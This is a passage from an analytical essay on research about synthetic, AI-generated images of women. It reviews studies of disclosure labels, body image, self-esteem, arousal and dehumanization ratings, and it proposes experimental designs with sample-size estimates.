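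*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* cites two surveys, one from Mexico and one from Pakistan, in which young people with more exposure to generative AI were less satisfied with their bodies. The surveys are limited evidence that exposure causes dissatisfaction, because young people who are unhappy with their bodies might also seek it out more.

Disclosure could even have an effect of its own. Crolic, in *How Disclosure of Synthetic Humans in Advertising Shapes Women’s Self-Esteem*, predicted that telling people that a model is synthetic would make them feel more objectified and that this would lower women's self-esteem. Crolic designed three studies to test these ideas:

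| Participants | Advertisement | What varied | What participants rated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 597 women and men | Clothing | Disclosure or none | Objectification |
| 290 women | Clothing | Disclosure or none | Objectification and self-esteem |
| 384 women | Perfume | Disclosure or none, and a body or a face | Self-esteem |

The disclosure was a short note that the models were computer-generated or AI-generated and "not real people". These studies do not appear to have been published in a journal, so they are more useful for their hypotheses than as evidence. One reason the main prediction might be right is that a company using a synthetic model has shown that it needed only a woman's appearance. A viewer could take this to mean that real women are replaceable, and treating people as replaceable is one of Nussbaum's features of objectification. The perfume study would also help auditors because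 it tests whether disclosure affects women differently when the advertisement shows a body instead of a face.

Believing that a figure is synthetic changes how people respond to the picture itself. Alessandro Demichelis and Alessandro Ansani wanted to find out whether AI-generated images can be as sexually arousing as real photographs, according to Jewish Business News' *Blurred Lines Study*. In a 2024 experiment, their team showed 108 participants photographs of male and female models in underwear or swimwear, and told them that some were AI-generated and others were taken by professional photographers. Participants reported less arousal when they believed a picture was AI-generated, a small to medium difference (d = 0.43).

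*Anti-AI Bias Toward Couple Images and Couple Counseling* (Döring and Mohseni, 2025) reports an experiment with 2,658 adults in Germany. Participants rated identical pictures of romantic couples less positively when the pictures were labeled as AI-generated rather than as photographs (d = 0.21). If the ratings were normally distributed, the average rating under the AI label would be at about the 42nd percentile of ratings under the photograph label. The pictures were romantic rather than explicit, so the result may not apply to sexualized pictures. Döring and Mohseni also reviewed 15 earlier publications that used such labels on art, news, health advice and other content, and 11 found a bias against AI.

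A label can therefore make a picture less appealing without protecting the women who see it, so developers should not assume that a label that reduces arousal also reduces the effect on body image. These findings are compatible because they concern different judgments. Believing that the person shown is real may make a picture more arousing or moving, but a viewer can feel that her own waist is too thick by comparing it with one she knows is invented.

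### When there is no mind to deny

Researchers who study how viewers treat other women often measure whether viewers deny those women a mind. They usually ask viewers to rate a woman's agency, which is the ability to think, plan and act, and her experience, which is the ability to feel things such as pain. They also ask similar questions about whether she can be morally responsible and whether it would be wrong to hurt her. Low ratings on both agency and experience count as dehumanization.

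In *What drives female objectification?*, Kellie, Blake and Brooks (2019) collected such ratings for photographs of 56 real women in clothes ranging from bikinis to blazers. One group of 279 people judged how attractive each woman was, how old she looked and how likely she was to have casual sex. Another 1,695 people rated each woman's mind and moral status. This second group attributed less mind and moral status to women whom the first group considered more open to casual sex, but tended to attribute more of both to attractive women.

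The two judgments had opposite effects even though they were correlated at 0.70. That matters for image generators, which tend to idealize people and sometimes sexualize them. A beautiful figure in a low-cut top might get a middling score for her mind because her beauty raised it and her clothes lowered it. Someone using only that score might conclude that the clothes had no effect.

Rating a real woman as barely able to plan or feel pain is a mistake, and potentially a dangerous one. Kellie and colleagues cite research in which people were more willing to inflict pain on someone they considered less able to suffer. But a synthetic figure can't plan or feel pain, so a viewer who gives her the lowest possible rating may simply know that the picture was generated.

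Suppose, with invented numbers, that people rate the minds of two synthetic figures from 1 to 7. Those who don't know that the figures are synthetic give the clothed one an average of 5 and the sexualized one an average of 4. The researchers then tell a second group how the pictures were made. In that group, 60% answer 1 for both figures because neither exists, while the other 40% rate the characters as the first group did:

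| | Clothed figure | Sexualized figure | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Viewers who don't know | 5.0 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Viewers who know | 2.6 | 2.2 | 0.4 |

Most of the second group answered the question about a picture rather than a woman, so it would be wrong to conclude from the averages that disclosure made viewers dehumanize both women, or from the differences that it made them more than twice as fair to the sexualized one.

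The same problem can arise without labels. If sexualized figures have smoother skin and more perfect bodies, viewers may be quicker to guess that they are synthetic and rate them lower for that reason alone. Researchers should ask participants whether they thought each figure was real, and analyse those answers separately. They could also ask how the picture presents the character, for example whether she seems to be making decisions. That question makes sense even for a synthetic figure, though the answer describes only the picture and doesn't establish that anyone was wronged.

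To find out whether synthetic pictures lead people to dehumanize women, researchers have to test how viewers respond to real women afterwards. They could show one randomly chosen group 20 sexualized synthetic women and another group the same figures in ordinary clothes and poses. Both groups would then watch recorded job interviews, presented as a separate study, with real women and men who had agreed to this use. Participants would rate the candidates' competence and feelings, choose whom to hire, and try to remember what each one said. The experiments with generated pictures and virtual influencers described above don't answer this question because they measured viewers' feelings about themselves or their bonds with a character.

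Including male candidates matters because if the sexualized pictures lowered ratings of both sexes equally, they might only have made participants distracted or irritable. If only the women's ratings fell, that would be evidence that viewers had applied something from the synthetic figures to real women. The candidates should wear similar clothes in the recordings, so that differences in dress don't hide a small effect.

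Such an experiment would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations between two groups, it would need about 392 people in each (2 × 2.8² / 0.2²). Testing whether a label removes that effect requires four groups, because participants see either sexualized or ordinary figures, with or without the label. Each group would need about 784 people, for a total of 3,136, more than ten times as many as took part in *Filtering Trust*.
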